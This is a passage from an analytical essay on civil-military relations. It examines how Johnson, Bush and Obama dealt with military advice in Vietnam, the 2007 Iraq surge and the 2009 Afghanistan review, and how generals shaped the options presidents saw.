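The Pentagon did study Johnson's question. McNamara's aide John McNaughton suggested points for the Joint Chiefs to address, and McNamara received their study before he left for Saigon on July 16, according to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*. Military staff assessed a military plan in about two weeks, after the commander had asked for the troops. State Department records show that the chiefs sent McNamara a further paper on their concept for the war on August 27, a month after Johnson's decision.

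On the afternoon of July 21, Ball argued for leaving Vietnam. He said that the United States could not win, that public support would fall as casualties rose, as it had during the Korean War, and that accepting a short-term loss would be better. Johnson questioned him at length and worried that other countries would call America a paper tiger. Ball received a fair hearing, but his listeners had largely made up their minds. Three weeks earlier, Bundy had advised the president to "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal.

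### Who chose the targets

Johnson paid much closer attention to the bombing. On July 26, minutes before a meeting, he telephoned Russell about two missile sites, known as 6 and 7, one of which might have shot down an American plane. Johnson knew which commanders wanted to hit only these sites and which wanted to hit all seven, and that the other five were within about 15 miles of Hanoi. He approved an attack on 6 and 7.

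He had good reasons to decide this himself. Soviet crews might have been operating the missiles, and he thought bombing Hanoi could bring other countries into the war, as China had entered the Korean War in 1950. Poole and Andrade conclude that the Joint Chiefs seriously underestimated how much this danger worried the White House.

The chiefs objected that by withholding targets, Johnson gave the enemy time and made the United States look irresolute. They had wanted to destroy major oil facilities in the first three days, but the United States did not bomb them until June 1966. The chiefs also could not argue their case at the Tuesday lunches where Johnson discussed the war with Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, which Wheeler began attending regularly only in late 1967. According to the foreword to Van Staaveren (2002), *Gradual Failure*, an official Air Force history, the service had never operated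 "with so many restraints and to so little effect". The failure of limited bombing does not prove that unlimited bombing would have worked, and General Johnson had given a reason in 1964 to think it would not.

### Three explanations

The Army officer H. R. McMaster argues in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that Johnson and McNamara misled the Joint Chiefs, who went along with the deception out of loyalty to their own services and to civilian control. McNamara's undisclosed limit and his advice about staging the June meeting support the charge against the civilians. The charge against the chiefs is too strong if it means that they hid their views from the president, because they objected in writing throughout 1964 and Greene gave Johnson his estimate in person.

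McMaster also faults Wheeler for not arguing forcefully on December 1. Poole and Andrade reply that Wheeler expected to lose, which explains a mild presentation but does not excuse it. They work for the chairman's history office, so they have some interest in defending the chiefs, though the meeting notes they quote show frequent dissent. They also argue that it was not the chiefs' job to take their disagreements to the public, but officers can decline to campaign against a president and still answer Congress candidly when it asks what a war will require.

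Leslie Gelb, who had directed work on the Pentagon Papers, and the political scientist Richard Betts doubted that deception explains much. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), they argued that presidents heard the pessimists, knew that victory was unlikely, and did what seemed necessary to avoid defeat. The recordings fit this argument well. Johnson told McNamara on June 10 that the new troops might not bring victory but that the United States would lose what it had without them. In his memoir, *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he wrote that a retreat would have opened the path to a third world war.

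But Johnson knew the odds only roughly. Nobody gave him a probability of success for the ground war, and on July 21 McNamara and Wheeler told him there was no major risk of catastrophe. He could reasonably have thought he was risking a stalemate. A better estimate might not have changed his mind, given how much he feared the political consequences of leaving, but it would have made it harder to commit troops in installments without telling the public how many might follow. On July 26 he told Russell he wanted to avoid calling up the reserves because it would be "too dramatic".

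Cohen blames "loose assumptions, unasked questions, and thin analysis" for the failure in Vietnam. He is right about the assumptions and the analysis, but Johnson did ask some of the important questions and failed to pursue them. When Wheeler said that the enemy would have to fight somewhere, the discussion moved on, and Johnson approved the troops within a week. Churchill, by contrast, had asked again when Brooke could not explain where German invaders would find their fuel.

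Officers who complain that civilians interfered too much mostly mean the bombing, while Cohen's complaint that civilians asked too little is mostly about the ground war. The president had to approve or reject each air target near Hanoi, and the political danger was obvious. The ground strategy came to him as a request for a number of troops. McNamara could bargain over the number without examining how Westmoreland would use the troops, and the chiefs, who might have examined this, thought they should support the commander.

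After the war, many officers remembered civilian interference better than the failure to question the strategy. They took Vietnam as proof of the normal theory, and credited the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 to politicians leaving the military alone.

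## Deference and the political cost of overruling generals: Iraq, 2004 to 2007

By June 12, 2006, President George W. Bush had privately concluded that the strategy of General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, was not working and could not work. In July he still told reporters that he relied on Casey's judgement about when to withdraw troops, and that he had told him, "You decide, General." Bush let the strategy run until January 2007. His deference differed from that of Johnson, who had approved a ground strategy in Vietnam that his advisers never properly examined.

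*Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023) uses interviews with dozens of former officials and senior officers to explain why presidents do this. Payne argues that a president has the right to be wrong but may lack the political support to use it. The public trusts generals more than politicians, and officers have many ways to make disagreement known.

### What the public expects of a wartime president

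In Gallup polls during the Iraq War, an average of 76 percent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, compared with 40 percent for the presidency. According to *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025), the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan widened the gap in public confidence between the military and elected officials. A president whose war was going badly therefore could not count on the public to blame the officers running it.

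People who trust officers do not necessarily want the president to obey them, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Payne cites surveys in which 67 percent of civilians in 1998, and 83 percent in a more recent one, thought a wartime president should "basically follow the advice of the generals". But when Kori Schake and the retired general James Mattis offered that sentence as one of four options in 2013, only 18 percent chose it. The most popular option, at 41 percent, was for the president to manage the broad objectives and leave the details to generals, which is the normal theory's division of labor.

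In 1998 and 1999, 53 percent of Americans agreed that high-ranking civilians rather than high-ranking officers should have the final say on whether to use force. Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, put the same statement to 913 people in June 2021, and 43 percent agreed. They suspect the public blamed politicians more than officers for the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan.

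Krebs, Ralston and a colleague had asked 1,921 people more directly about disagreements in June 2019, when Donald Trump was president. Just over half said the president should reject a mission he thinks worthwhile if senior officers object to it. Nearly 40 percent said he should approve a mission he thinks is not worthwhile if officers support it. Just over 45 percent said he should follow officers' advice on how to use forces on the battlefield, even if he disagrees. Respondents were about as willing to let officers decide whether to fight as how to fight, which goes well beyond Huntington's bargain.

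Some of this deference came from distrust of a particular president. In 2019, 58 percent of Democrats but only 40 percent of Republicans would have let officers block a mission. In 2013, when Barack Obama was president, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats answered the four-option question by saying the president should follow the generals. When the question was repeated, the figures were 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats. Overruling the generals is therefore riskiest for a president when they agree with the other party. Bush faced that risk in the summer of 2006, when Casey hoped to reduce the American force and a dozen Democratic leaders in Congress were calling for withdrawals to begin by the end of the year.

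In *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012 to test whether officers' views change opinions about a specific use of force. They told some respondents that military leaders favored an action, told others that military leaders opposed it, and told the rest nothing, according to Brookings' *Which Military Opinions to Listen To*. Military opposition reduced support by an average of 7 percentage points, while approval raised it by 3. Republicans responded most strongly, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), and Bush, as a Republican president, depended on their support.

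Later experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews, suggest why opinions moved. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found that officers' views affected whether people thought a mission was legitimate more than whether they expected it to succeed. The public seems to treat a general's support partly as permission. But respondents heard the generals' view without a reply from the president or attacks from his opponents, so the effect in a real dispute could be smaller or much larger than 7 points.

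Bush had faced public dissent from several retired generals, who called in the spring of 2006 for the removal of his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Serving officers could also dissent by resigning, retiring early or telling Congress what they thought. Admiral Michael Mullen, then the head of the Navy, told Payne that Bush did not want people to "accuse him of bullying the chiefs". Firing a general also carries political risk. In a YouGov poll from Trump's second term, 65 percent preferred to keep experienced generals who disagreed with current policies and 15 percent preferred to fire them, although the question reminded respondents that the military would lose experience if they were fired.

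### The strategy Bush stopped believing in

Casey took command in mid-2004, the year after the invasion. He found no written statement of what the administration wanted to achieve in Iraq, and he recalled getting "a lot of questions" but little direction. So he wrote his own plan, under which American forces would train Iraqi soldiers and police, hand over security to them, and leave as conditions allowed. Bush approved each version and extended Casey's tour.

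In February 2006 bombers attacked the al-Askari mosque, and Iraq began to slide into civil war. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) puts civilian deaths at more than 1,500 a month by August. Casey thought the underlying problem was that Iraq's rival groups had not agreed on how to share power, and that more American troops would bring only temporary relief. But Bush came to think that Iraqis could not settle their political differences until they were safer.

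The argument was as much about Iraqi politics as about military operations, so Casey's training gave him less of an advantage than it would have on a question about supply lines. Cohen's unequal dialogue should bring this kind of disagreement into the open. Bush had put Cohen's *Supreme Command* on his vacation reading list in 2002, but Casey did not know that the White House doubted his strategy. Casey recalled that when he tried to explain how the conflict was changing, "it wasn't connecting".

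In the summer of 2006, Casey tried twice to restore order in Baghdad, in operations called Together Forward I and II. Both depended on large numbers of Iraqi troops. Many never turned up, and many of those who did were complicit in the sectarian violence. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later called the first "an empty operation", but nobody in the White House objected to the second.

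Meghan O'Sullivan, who handled Iraq on the National Security Council staff, thought Bush wanted to give Casey a chance to prove the strategy could work. Payne is skeptical, because Bush had already decided it couldn't. He points out that Bush overruled his commanders only after the congressional elections in November, when he had less to lose. The timing fits Payne's explanation, but Bush also needed time to find an alternative, and Rumsfeld, who resisted changing course, stayed in office until the elections.

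Payne calls Bush's behavior deferring, the simplest of four strategies that presidents use to avoid the political cost of overruling generals. Stacking the deck means steering officers toward recommending what the president already wants. Side-stepping means bypassing officers who disagree and taking advice from others. Horse-trading means compromising with officers or offering them something else they value. Bush used the other three strategies in the months before he announced his decision.

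### How the White House got its five brigades

Hadley believed that an open wartime split between a president and his military would be a constitutional crisis, so he wanted the request for a new strategy to come from the officers. Over the summer, National Security Council staff sent Casey about fifty difficult questions. On August 17 Bush hinted that if Iraqi forces could not secure the country, Americans would. Casey stood by his plan and offered no alternative, which he later regretted.

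The questions resembled Churchill's letters about the Victor exercise, but Churchill told Brooke plainly which assumptions he doubted. The White House instead hoped Casey would change his mind without having to be told that the president had already done so.

Casey did not take the hint, but General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, quietly began a review. By autumn several groups were studying the war separately. Pace had a panel of colonels, whose conclusions Casey thought were close to the existing plan, and the National Security Council staff were working on plans for a larger force. A bipartisan commission, the Iraq Study Group, was preparing its own report. In October Hadley tilted the military's review toward reinforcement by giving Pace a staff study that recommended five more brigades, so that the idea could emerge from the military itself. When the formal review began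 in November, Hadley told the officials running it that they had to give the president the option of a surge, as the proposed reinforcement became known.

*Reflections on Lessons Encountered* (Hooker and Collins, 2015) describes three main choices for Bush. He could hand over to Iraqi forces faster, pull back from Baghdad and let the factions fight, or send many more troops to protect the population. Most senior officers preferred a faster handover. The Joint Chiefs worried about exhausting the Army and having too few troops for a crisis elsewhere, while several commanders thought more American troops would provoke more resistance.

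Other officers disagreed, and the White House sought them out. O'Sullivan had been consulting General David Petraeus, who was in Kansas revising the Army's manual on fighting insurgencies. She asked how many troops he would want if he were in command, and he answered, "Everything you can get your hands on." Jack Keane, a retired general, helped the staff work out what that meant in practice. Casey had proposed about 9,000 more troops, roughly two brigades, and was surprised that the White House was considering five brigades.

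This side-stepping gave Bush the second military opinion he needed to challenge his commander's figure. But Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that a leader learns most from opposed experts when they can answer each other, and Casey had little chance to answer Keane because he did not know about the advice. When he found out, he accused Keane of "advocating a policy for which you are not accountable". The chiefs were also angry that a retired general could see the president when they could not.

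In December Bush met the Joint Chiefs in their conference room, which Rumsfeld had long refused to enter. He promised to enlarge the Army and Marine Corps, which Payne cites as an example of horse-trading. The new recruits would arrive too late to help with the surge but would eventually relieve the strain that worried the chiefs most. The chiefs still doubted that the surge would work, and Bush had already decided that troop numbers had to rise. He later admitted that he had wanted to prevent leaks of any dissent, which could have encouraged Republicans in Congress to fight him over war funding.

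On January 10, 2007, Bush announced that he was sending about 30,000 more troops, including five Army brigades for Baghdad and 4,000 Marines for Anbar province in the west. Petraeus replaced Casey and moved American soldiers from large bases to small posts among the people they were protecting.

By then the public trusted Petraeus on Iraq more than it trusted Bush. Snyder (2009) observes in *Political Generals in Irregular War* that Petraeus became a dominant voice in the national debate about the war. This helped Bush defend the surge but made him dependent on another general. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, wanted a modest withdrawal in late 2007 to calm Congress, and he and Bush agreed that the proposal had to come from Petraeus. During months of gentle pressure, Petraeus told Gates, "[I] could make your life miserable." He eventually recommended a schedule close to the one Gates wanted,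 with the extra brigades out by July 2008.

### When a president defers and when he bargains

Payne suggests that a president's choice of strategy depends mainly on how strongly he holds his view and how much it differs from the military's.

| President's view | Close to the military's | Far from the military's |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly held | Horse-trading | Deferring |
| Strongly held | Stacking the deck | Side-stepping |

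In the summer of 2006 Bush held a fairly strong view that was very different from Casey's, but he deferred to Casey. To account for cases like this, Payne adds two more influences: how much a president fears political damage at that moment, and how skilled and experienced he is at managing officials. These additions are plausible, but the scheme now has four influences and lets presidents combine strategies, so it could fit almost any decision after the fact. Payne built it from the Iraq War and leaves the testing to others.

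President Obama faced the reverse disagreement over Iraq in 2011, when his commanders wanted to keep more troops there than he did. General Lloyd Austin, the commander in Iraq, first proposed leaving 20,000 to 24,000. After months of haggling, the figure was down to 10,000, and Mullen, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned in writing that going lower risked failure. Mullen saw the memo as ordinary professional advice. The White House feared that critics in Congress would use it, and turned to Mullen's deputy, General James Cartwright, for smaller options. If a frank written warning can look like a political threat, officers have a reason to soften their warnings and presidents have a reason not to ask for them.

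### Feaver's verdict

Feaver concluded in *The Right to Be Right* that the surge vindicated neither the professional supremacists nor the civilian supremacists. Bush would not have ordered the surge if he had followed his commanders' advice. But Feaver argued that simply overruling them might have provoked a revolt that destroyed the political support the surge needed. He thought Bush's mixture of persuasion and authority worked better than either deferring to the commanders or simply overruling them would have.

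Feaver had helped run the process he was judging while on the National Security Council staff, and he later wrote an account of it with Hadley and O'Sullivan that praises Bush for avoiding a split with the military. His position gave him unusual access, but other scholars cannot check his anonymous interviews. The risk of the revolt he feared is also hard to assess. Senior officers carried out Bush's decision, which could mean that the risk was small or that Bush's careful preparation had removed it.

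Richard Betts, who co-wrote *The Irony of Vietnam*, and the political scientist Michael Desch each replied to Feaver in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (2011). Desch had earlier blamed Rumsfeld for the poor relations between civilians and officers during the war. Rumsfeld's role complicates Feaver's account, because one of the main obstacles to the surge was a civilian whom Bush could dismiss at any time. Duck of Minerva's *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011) objected instead that by studying only the surge, Feaver had missed the chance to explain how presidents decide on troop deployments in general.

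Accounts differ on how the officers behaved. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, compares Bush to Lincoln finding Grant, and cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that officers tried to undermine the surge after Bush had approved it. Hooker and Collins, in a book from the National Defense University, credit senior officers with supporting the decision and call it a successful example of civil-military relations, partly because Bush consulted so widely. The gap in expertise on this question was smaller than usual because, as Hooker and Collins point out, many of the generals had spent their careers preparing for conventional war, while Bush had been following Iraq closely for at least four years.

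Bush's approach preserved his officers' cooperation but did less to establish who was right, because the White House spent months arranging agreement while Casey and the advocates of a surge never properly debated each other in front of the president. A franker exchange in June might have exposed weaknesses in both positions and led Casey to offer the alternatives he later wished he had.

### Whether the surge reduced the violence

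Violence fell sharply in 2007. American military deaths dropped from 126 in May to 23 in December, and civilian deaths from more than 1,700 to about 500. Supporters of the surge credited the extra troops and Petraeus's methods. Skeptics credited the Anbar Awakening, in which Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans turned against al-Qaida in Iraq from the autumn of 2006. Others thought killings fell because Sunni and Shia militias had already driven each other's communities out of mixed areas and had few targets left.

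Biddle and colleagues compared these explanations using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts that accounted for 90 percent of the incidents recorded in 2006. They found little sign that the sectarian killing had burned itself out by mid-2007, and concluded that the surge and the Awakening had depended on each other. According to a Belfer Center summary of the research, American firepower protected Sunnis who changed sides from retaliation. In return, their defections left fewer insurgents, and they identified those who kept fighting. Although the Awakening began before the surge, the overwhelming majority of its fighters joined after April 2007.

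The evidence is limited because nobody assigned troops or tribal alliances to districts at random, and all the interviewees had served with the coalition. In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, critics replied that violence in two of the four Baghdad neighborhoods they checked did not rise and fall around the Sunni fighters' arrival as the theory predicts. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Biddle and colleagues' own figures partly support this, since they imply about 2,000 civilian deaths a month in the second half of 2006, more than in May 2007. But American deaths kept rising until May. The surge probably made the decline faster and wider, but it was not the only cause.

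If the surge depended on the Awakening, Bush's delay may have done less harm than it appears. Five brigades sent in June 2006 would have arrived before the Sunni tribes changed sides in large numbers, and would probably have made slow progress with heavy casualties. But Bush did not delay for that reason, and nobody in the White House could have known in June that the tribes were about to change sides.

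The surge's supporters also hoped that better security would give Iraq's leaders time to reach a political settlement, but those leaders never reached a lasting one. American troops left in 2011, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki governed in the interests of the Shia majority, and by 2015 the Islamic State was a stronger threat than al-Qaida in Iraq had been. Some analysts blame the American withdrawal, while others think the surge's gains were always temporary. Casey seems to have underestimated how much additional troops could improve security, but he had reason to doubt that the improvement would last.

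## Who writes the list of options: Afghanistan, 2009

General Casey offered President Bush a single strategy for Iraq. Three years later, President Barack Obama's commanders offered him three options for Afghanistan. *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) describes how Obama confronted Defense Secretary Robert Gates and several senior officers on November 11, 2009, and complained, "You have given me one option."

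An option menu is the list of courses of action that advisers give a leader. The advisers who write it can steer a decision without misstating any facts, because a leader with little time and little expertise will usually choose from the list.

### The request for 40,000 troops

The White House and the Pentagon had already disagreed over troop numbers. When Obama took office in January 2009, his commanders asked for 30,000 more troops. The request came from work begun under Bush, but it surprised the new staff. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) recounts that a few officers at the White House doubted the calculations. A second review found an immediate need for only 13,000. The White House asked the Pentagon to check again, and the next answer was 17,000. Admiral Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested, "We've done our homework." Obama approved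 the 17,000 and later added 4,000, but his advisers now distrusted the Pentagon's estimates.

In June General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan and began his own assessment of the war, which leaked to the Washington Post in September. He warned that too few resources would probably mean failure, according to a history of the review from National Defense University Press. He also wrote that "without a new strategy, the mission should not be resourced". He wanted a counterinsurgency strategy, in which soldiers concentrate on protecting the population instead of killing insurgents.

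McChrystal put his troop numbers in a separate secret paper dated September 24. Accounts of the smallest option differ. NDU Press gives 8,500, while Davidson and colleagues list 20,000, which seems to be a later proposal from another general. Woodward read the paper itself, so his figure of 10,000 to 11,000 in *Obama's Wars* is probably the best guide to McChrystal's request. By the end of the review, Obama had heard at least six proposals.

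| Additional troops | Purpose | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pursue al-Qaeda with special forces and drones | Vice President Joe Biden |
| 10,000–11,000 | Mostly train Afghan forces | McChrystal |
| 20,000–25,000 | Protect the population on a narrower scale | General James Cartwright |
| 30,000, plus up to 3,000 | Disrupt the Taliban and start leaving in July 2011 | Gates (the number) and Obama (the terms) |
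| 40,000 | Counterinsurgency | McChrystal, who recommended it |
| 85,000 | A larger counterinsurgency | McChrystal |

### How three options became one

Sending 85,000 troops was politically impossible. The smallest option would have added trainers but no combat units to stop the Taliban's advance. That left 40,000. Some of Obama's staff called the list a "Goldilocks" menu because it put two throwaway choices around the one the military wanted.

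A leader who cannot judge how many troops a war needs may assume the middle option is moderate, but whoever sets the highest and lowest options determines which one is in the middle. A request for 40,000 troops looks restrained next to an option of 85,000, but it would have been the most ambitious choice on a list of zero, 10,000 and 40,000. All these figures could be honest estimates, so checking them one by one would not reveal how the range of options made one of them seem moderate.

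McChrystal's three options differed mainly in size, whereas Obama wanted options that differed in method. All three were based on the assumption that the United States had to push back the Taliban to keep al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan. At a meeting on September 30, Obama asked, "Do we really need to get to the Taliban to degrade al Qaeda?" He pointed out that the United States was making progress against al-Qaeda while the Taliban were gaining ground.

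Biden's proposal assumed the opposite. General Petraeus, who now commanded American forces across the region, countered that violence in Iraq had kept rising after American forces killed al-Qaeda's leader there in 2006. McChrystal, who had commanded special operations forces at the time, argued that killing terrorist leaders works only alongside counterinsurgency. According to NDU Press, having fewer bases would also have deprived the United States of some of the intelligence it needed to find its targets.

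A civilian would have found it hard to argue with two men with such experience. But the Iraqi example showed that killing a leader does not end an insurgency, and Biden wanted only to stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States. The objection about intelligence was stronger because it applied to that aim too.

Obama was unhappy with how the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman, had responded to his requests. Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, then produced a hybrid option of 20,000 to 25,000 troops, which combined some protection of the population with more emphasis on hunting terrorists. Neither Mullen nor the field commanders wanted the National Security Council to see it, because it did not fit their idea of counterinsurgency. They may have been right that it would fail, but by Feaver and Kohn's standard, Obama was still entitled to hear it. Mullen could have presented the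 option and explained why he opposed it.

Mullen and Petraeus arranged a war game to compare 20,000 troops with 40,000. Other military advisers urged the White House staff to boycott it because they thought the result was predetermined. As with the SIGMA games on Vietnam, the result would have depended on what the organizers assumed.

Civilian leaders also kept options off the list. Obama ruled out withdrawal. Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, wrote to Washington that Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, was an unlikely partner, which called into question an assumption behind the whole counterinsurgency plan. He thought that more effort in Pakistan, where the Taliban had a refuge, might do more good than more troops in Afghanistan. Gates dismissed early talks with the Taliban, telling Obama that he saw no chance of real reconciliation until they were under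 pressure. This prediction about the Taliban's politics needed as much testing as the troop figures did.

### The price of saying no

While Obama was deciding, his commanders' views kept appearing in public. On September 4 the Washington Post quoted Petraeus as saying that success was unlikely without many more troops. McChrystal's assessment leaked next, and then the figure of 40,000 troops. On October 1, while Biden's proposal for a smaller effort aimed at terrorists was still under discussion, someone asked McChrystal after a speech in London whether such an effort could succeed. He replied, "The short answer is: No."

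Obama told Mullen and Gates that the speech had put him in a box. If he refused the troops and the war went badly, everyone would know that his commander had warned him. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, thought no Democratic president "can go against military advice, especially if he asked for it". Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) treats this remark as the theme of Woodward's book. Later surveys on military opposition suggest that Panetta was right to worry but overstated the constraint.

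Mullen assured Obama that nobody had intended to trap him, and McChrystal admitted to Petraeus that he had made a mistake. Hooker and Collins accept that the officers did not coordinate a campaign, but public statements can narrow a president's choices whether or not anyone means them to. The statements also made officials less candid in private. Leaks hurt the other side of the debate too, since Eikenberry's cable soon reached the press and damaged his standing with Karzai's government.

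Much of this story depends on Woodward, who relied on interviews and on documents that officials chose to give him. A review of his book *Obama's Wars* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* cautions that the book is not a comprehensive account. Both the people who felt manipulated and those accused of manipulation had good reason to talk to him.

### What Obama chose

On December 1 Obama announced he would send 30,000 troops and start withdrawing them in July 2011. He also let Gates add up to 3,000 more at his discretion. Gates had suggested 30,000 as a compromise, but Obama set the terms. He lowered the goal from defeating the Taliban to disrupting them, and spent a day dictating a detailed order because he feared the Pentagon would reopen the decision.

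The commanders got up to 33,000 of the 40,000 troops they wanted, but not the goal or the open-ended schedule. The list of options therefore seems to have influenced the number more than the terms. Obama's number was also exactly halfway between Cartwright's lower figure and McChrystal's recommendation. A former White House official quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* said that splitting the difference is dangerous because planners who expect the president to halve their request will double it. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts the same thing, but there is no good evidence that McChrystal padded his request.

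Obama wrote his own option instead of choosing from those he was given, but this left the experts less time to examine the result. The review took nine meetings and about 25 hours, yet the regional and field commands were briefed on the withdrawal date only in late November, days before the speech. Some commanders reportedly accepted the date because they expected to show enough progress by then to win an extension. If so, they had agreed to Obama's wording while planning for a longer war than he was.

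More options would not necessarily have produced a better strategy. In *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, Warden (2013) credits Obama with weighing several options but thinks the plan he chose rested on questionable logic. According to NDU Press, Obama reached roughly the same conclusions as a White House review under Bush had a year earlier.

### Goals first or options first

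In *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013), Janine Davidson, a political scientist who worked on military plans in Obama's Pentagon, traces the friction to how the armed forces train officers to plan. Officers want a goal before they plan, while presidents want options before they choose a goal. She doubts that personalities or scheming explain much of the friction.

Under the military's rules, planning starts from an "end state", the situation the president wants when the operation is over. The defense secretary sends guidance to the Joint Staff, which passes it to a regional command. Planners there work out which units to send, in what order and with what supplies. The commander returns a recommended course of action, and the Joint Staff checks whether the forces are available. This process can take weeks or months.

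A president usually cannot describe an end state without knowing what it would require. Obama could not sensibly decide whether to defeat the Taliban or merely weaken them until someone told him how many troops and years each goal would take, and how many casualties to expect. When he asked for options, the officers waited for a goal or assumed one. McChrystal's answer in October, "you describe the mission and we'll do whatever we need to carry it out", was loyal but did not help Obama choose the mission.

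Davidson and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation for the Goldilocks menu. Planners are supposed to develop several courses of action, but they often have time to work out only one in detail. They add rougher "high" and "low" versions of it, so the president sees three numbers but only one detailed plan. Obama seems to have recognized part of the problem. He told aides that the military's advice depended heavily on the instructions he and Gates had given, and that McChrystal's mission covered only Afghanistan even though many of the difficulties came from Pakistan.

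This account explains why the first list was so narrow, but not why Mullen resisted Cartwright's option after the president had asked for an alternative. Routine planning may have produced the list, but Mullen and the commanders defended it because they believed in the plan.

Davidson and colleagues think officers should give presidents rough estimates before anyone has settled on a goal. Their model is a public letter about Syria's civil war that General Martin Dempsey, Mullen's successor, sent to a senator in 2013. Dempsey described five military options in plain language, each with its own end state, costs and risks. But he wrote the letter after more than two years of planning, so it is weak evidence that officers can produce such a list quickly. Officers also fear that a president will treat a rough estimate as a promise, or tell the public that the military has endorsed an idea that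 officers only mentioned.

### What counts as "best military advice"

Officers are taught to give the president their "best military advice", but they disagree about what it should include. The narrow view, which follows Huntington's bargain, is that an officer should say only what the mission requires. If McChrystal had thought the war needed 40,000 troops but asked for 25,000 because Congress might accept that number, Obama would not have heard the military judgement he was entitled to.

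Hooker and Collins take the broader view that a chairman or a regional commander faces no purely military questions. Advice that ignores money, allies and public patience may be useless to a president, as the 85,000-troop option was. Critics reply that a military career does not prepare officers to judge such things, and that officers may present political opinions with the authority of their military position.

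The 2009 review exposes a weakness in the narrow view. McChrystal labeled his recommendation "Professional Military Judgment", but it depended on beliefs about Karzai's government and about the link between the Taliban and al-Qaeda. A war plan depends on such beliefs even when the officer who writes it leaves them unstated. The officer can state them, say which troop numbers depend on them, and offer another plan for a president who does not share them.

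The word "best" also encourages officers to settle on one answer before they reach the White House. This helps a president who has already chosen a goal and wants to know how to achieve it, but Obama was still choosing his goal.

### The Pentagon against the White House

Some senior civilians sided largely with the commanders. Gates supported their approach and much of their troop request, though he was more willing than they were to limit the goals. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton also supported a large increase. After the decision, Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said publicly that the pace of withdrawal would depend on conditions in Afghanistan, which was closer to what the commanders wanted than a fixed schedule would have been. The dispute could therefore loosely be described as one between the Pentagon and the White House.

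Davidson and colleagues explain why Pentagon civilians often side with officers. A former official told them that if the secretary's office and the Joint Staff agree before a White House meeting, "we have two votes", but if they disagree, their votes cancel out. Agreeing beforehand gives the department more influence, but it deprives the president of a check on military advice. If civilians and officers settle their differences at the Pentagon, he may never learn what they were.

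Several of the doubters had long military careers: Cartwright was a serving Marine general, Eikenberry had retired from the Army to become ambassador, and Lieutenant General Douglas Lute coordinated war policy at the White House. Obama therefore had advisers with enough expertise to challenge the commanders. But they mostly worked outside the chain of command that wrote the official options, so they criticized the commanders' plan and seldom gave him a finished alternative.

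Sheppard and Groves (2015) call the military "hardly blameless" but think that both Bush and Obama could have reduced the tension by trying harder to understand their officers. Better relations might have brought Cartwright's option forward sooner, but they would have done less to address the assumptions that Gates, Clinton and the commanders shared.

### The Afghanistan War Commission

Congress created the independent Afghanistan War Commission in 2021 to study American decisions throughout the war. The law requires it to examine how officials developed the options they gave policymakers. At its June 2025 hearing on the surge, former officials disagreed about what had gone wrong, according to the commission's *Obama-Era Afghanistan War Surge Debated By Key U.S. and Afghan Leaders* (2025). Lute blamed failures of strategy and said that Washington had put enormous effort into making decisions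 but too little into tracking how they were carried out. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official, said there was no single villain or mistake.

Eikenberry testified that once military force dominates a discussion, people start saying it is time to "listen to the generals", and diplomacy gets crowded out. He had opposed the commanders' plan in 2009, so his testimony also defends his own record. But the Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) raises the related question of whether starting large operations before formally approaching the Taliban weakened America's position in later talks. The commission is studying both the alternatives that officials rejected and those they never considered.

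Other witnesses criticized the 18-month limit, which Obama had added himself. Michael Nagata, a retired general who had worked at the embassy in Pakistan, said it made Pakistani leaders doubt that the United States was serious. Jawed Ludin, a former Afghan deputy foreign minister, called the timelines "hugely unhelpful". They spoke after the Taliban retook the country in 2021, when any sign of American impatience was bound to look like a mistake. Without a limit, though, Obama risked another open-ended commitment and another request for troops.

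The Afghanistan War Commission has described its findings so far as themes for further study, not conclusions. By the end of July 2026 it had interviewed 307 people, and that year the White House gave it documents on Obama's deliberations. But its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists important records of the surge and the 2009 review among those still missing. *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026) announced a one-year extension in August, so the final report is now due in August 2027. The missing records may show which other options planners drafted in 2009 and who decided that Obama would not see them.

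## Hiring a second set of analysts: Team B and the Office of Special Plans

President Obama heard a smaller troop option for Afghanistan in 2009 because General Cartwright wrote one that his chairman opposed. A leader who does not want to depend on a willing insider can commission alternative analysis, a second assessment of the same question by people outside the body that made the first. Outsiders may notice an assumption that the first team no longer questions, or draw a different conclusion from the same evidence.

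But an official who dislikes an assessment usually knows which outside experts dislike it too, and can hire them. The leader then learns nothing new from their conclusion, because the official could have predicted it in advance. Their evidence and arguments may still be new, but judging those takes the expertise that the leader lacked.

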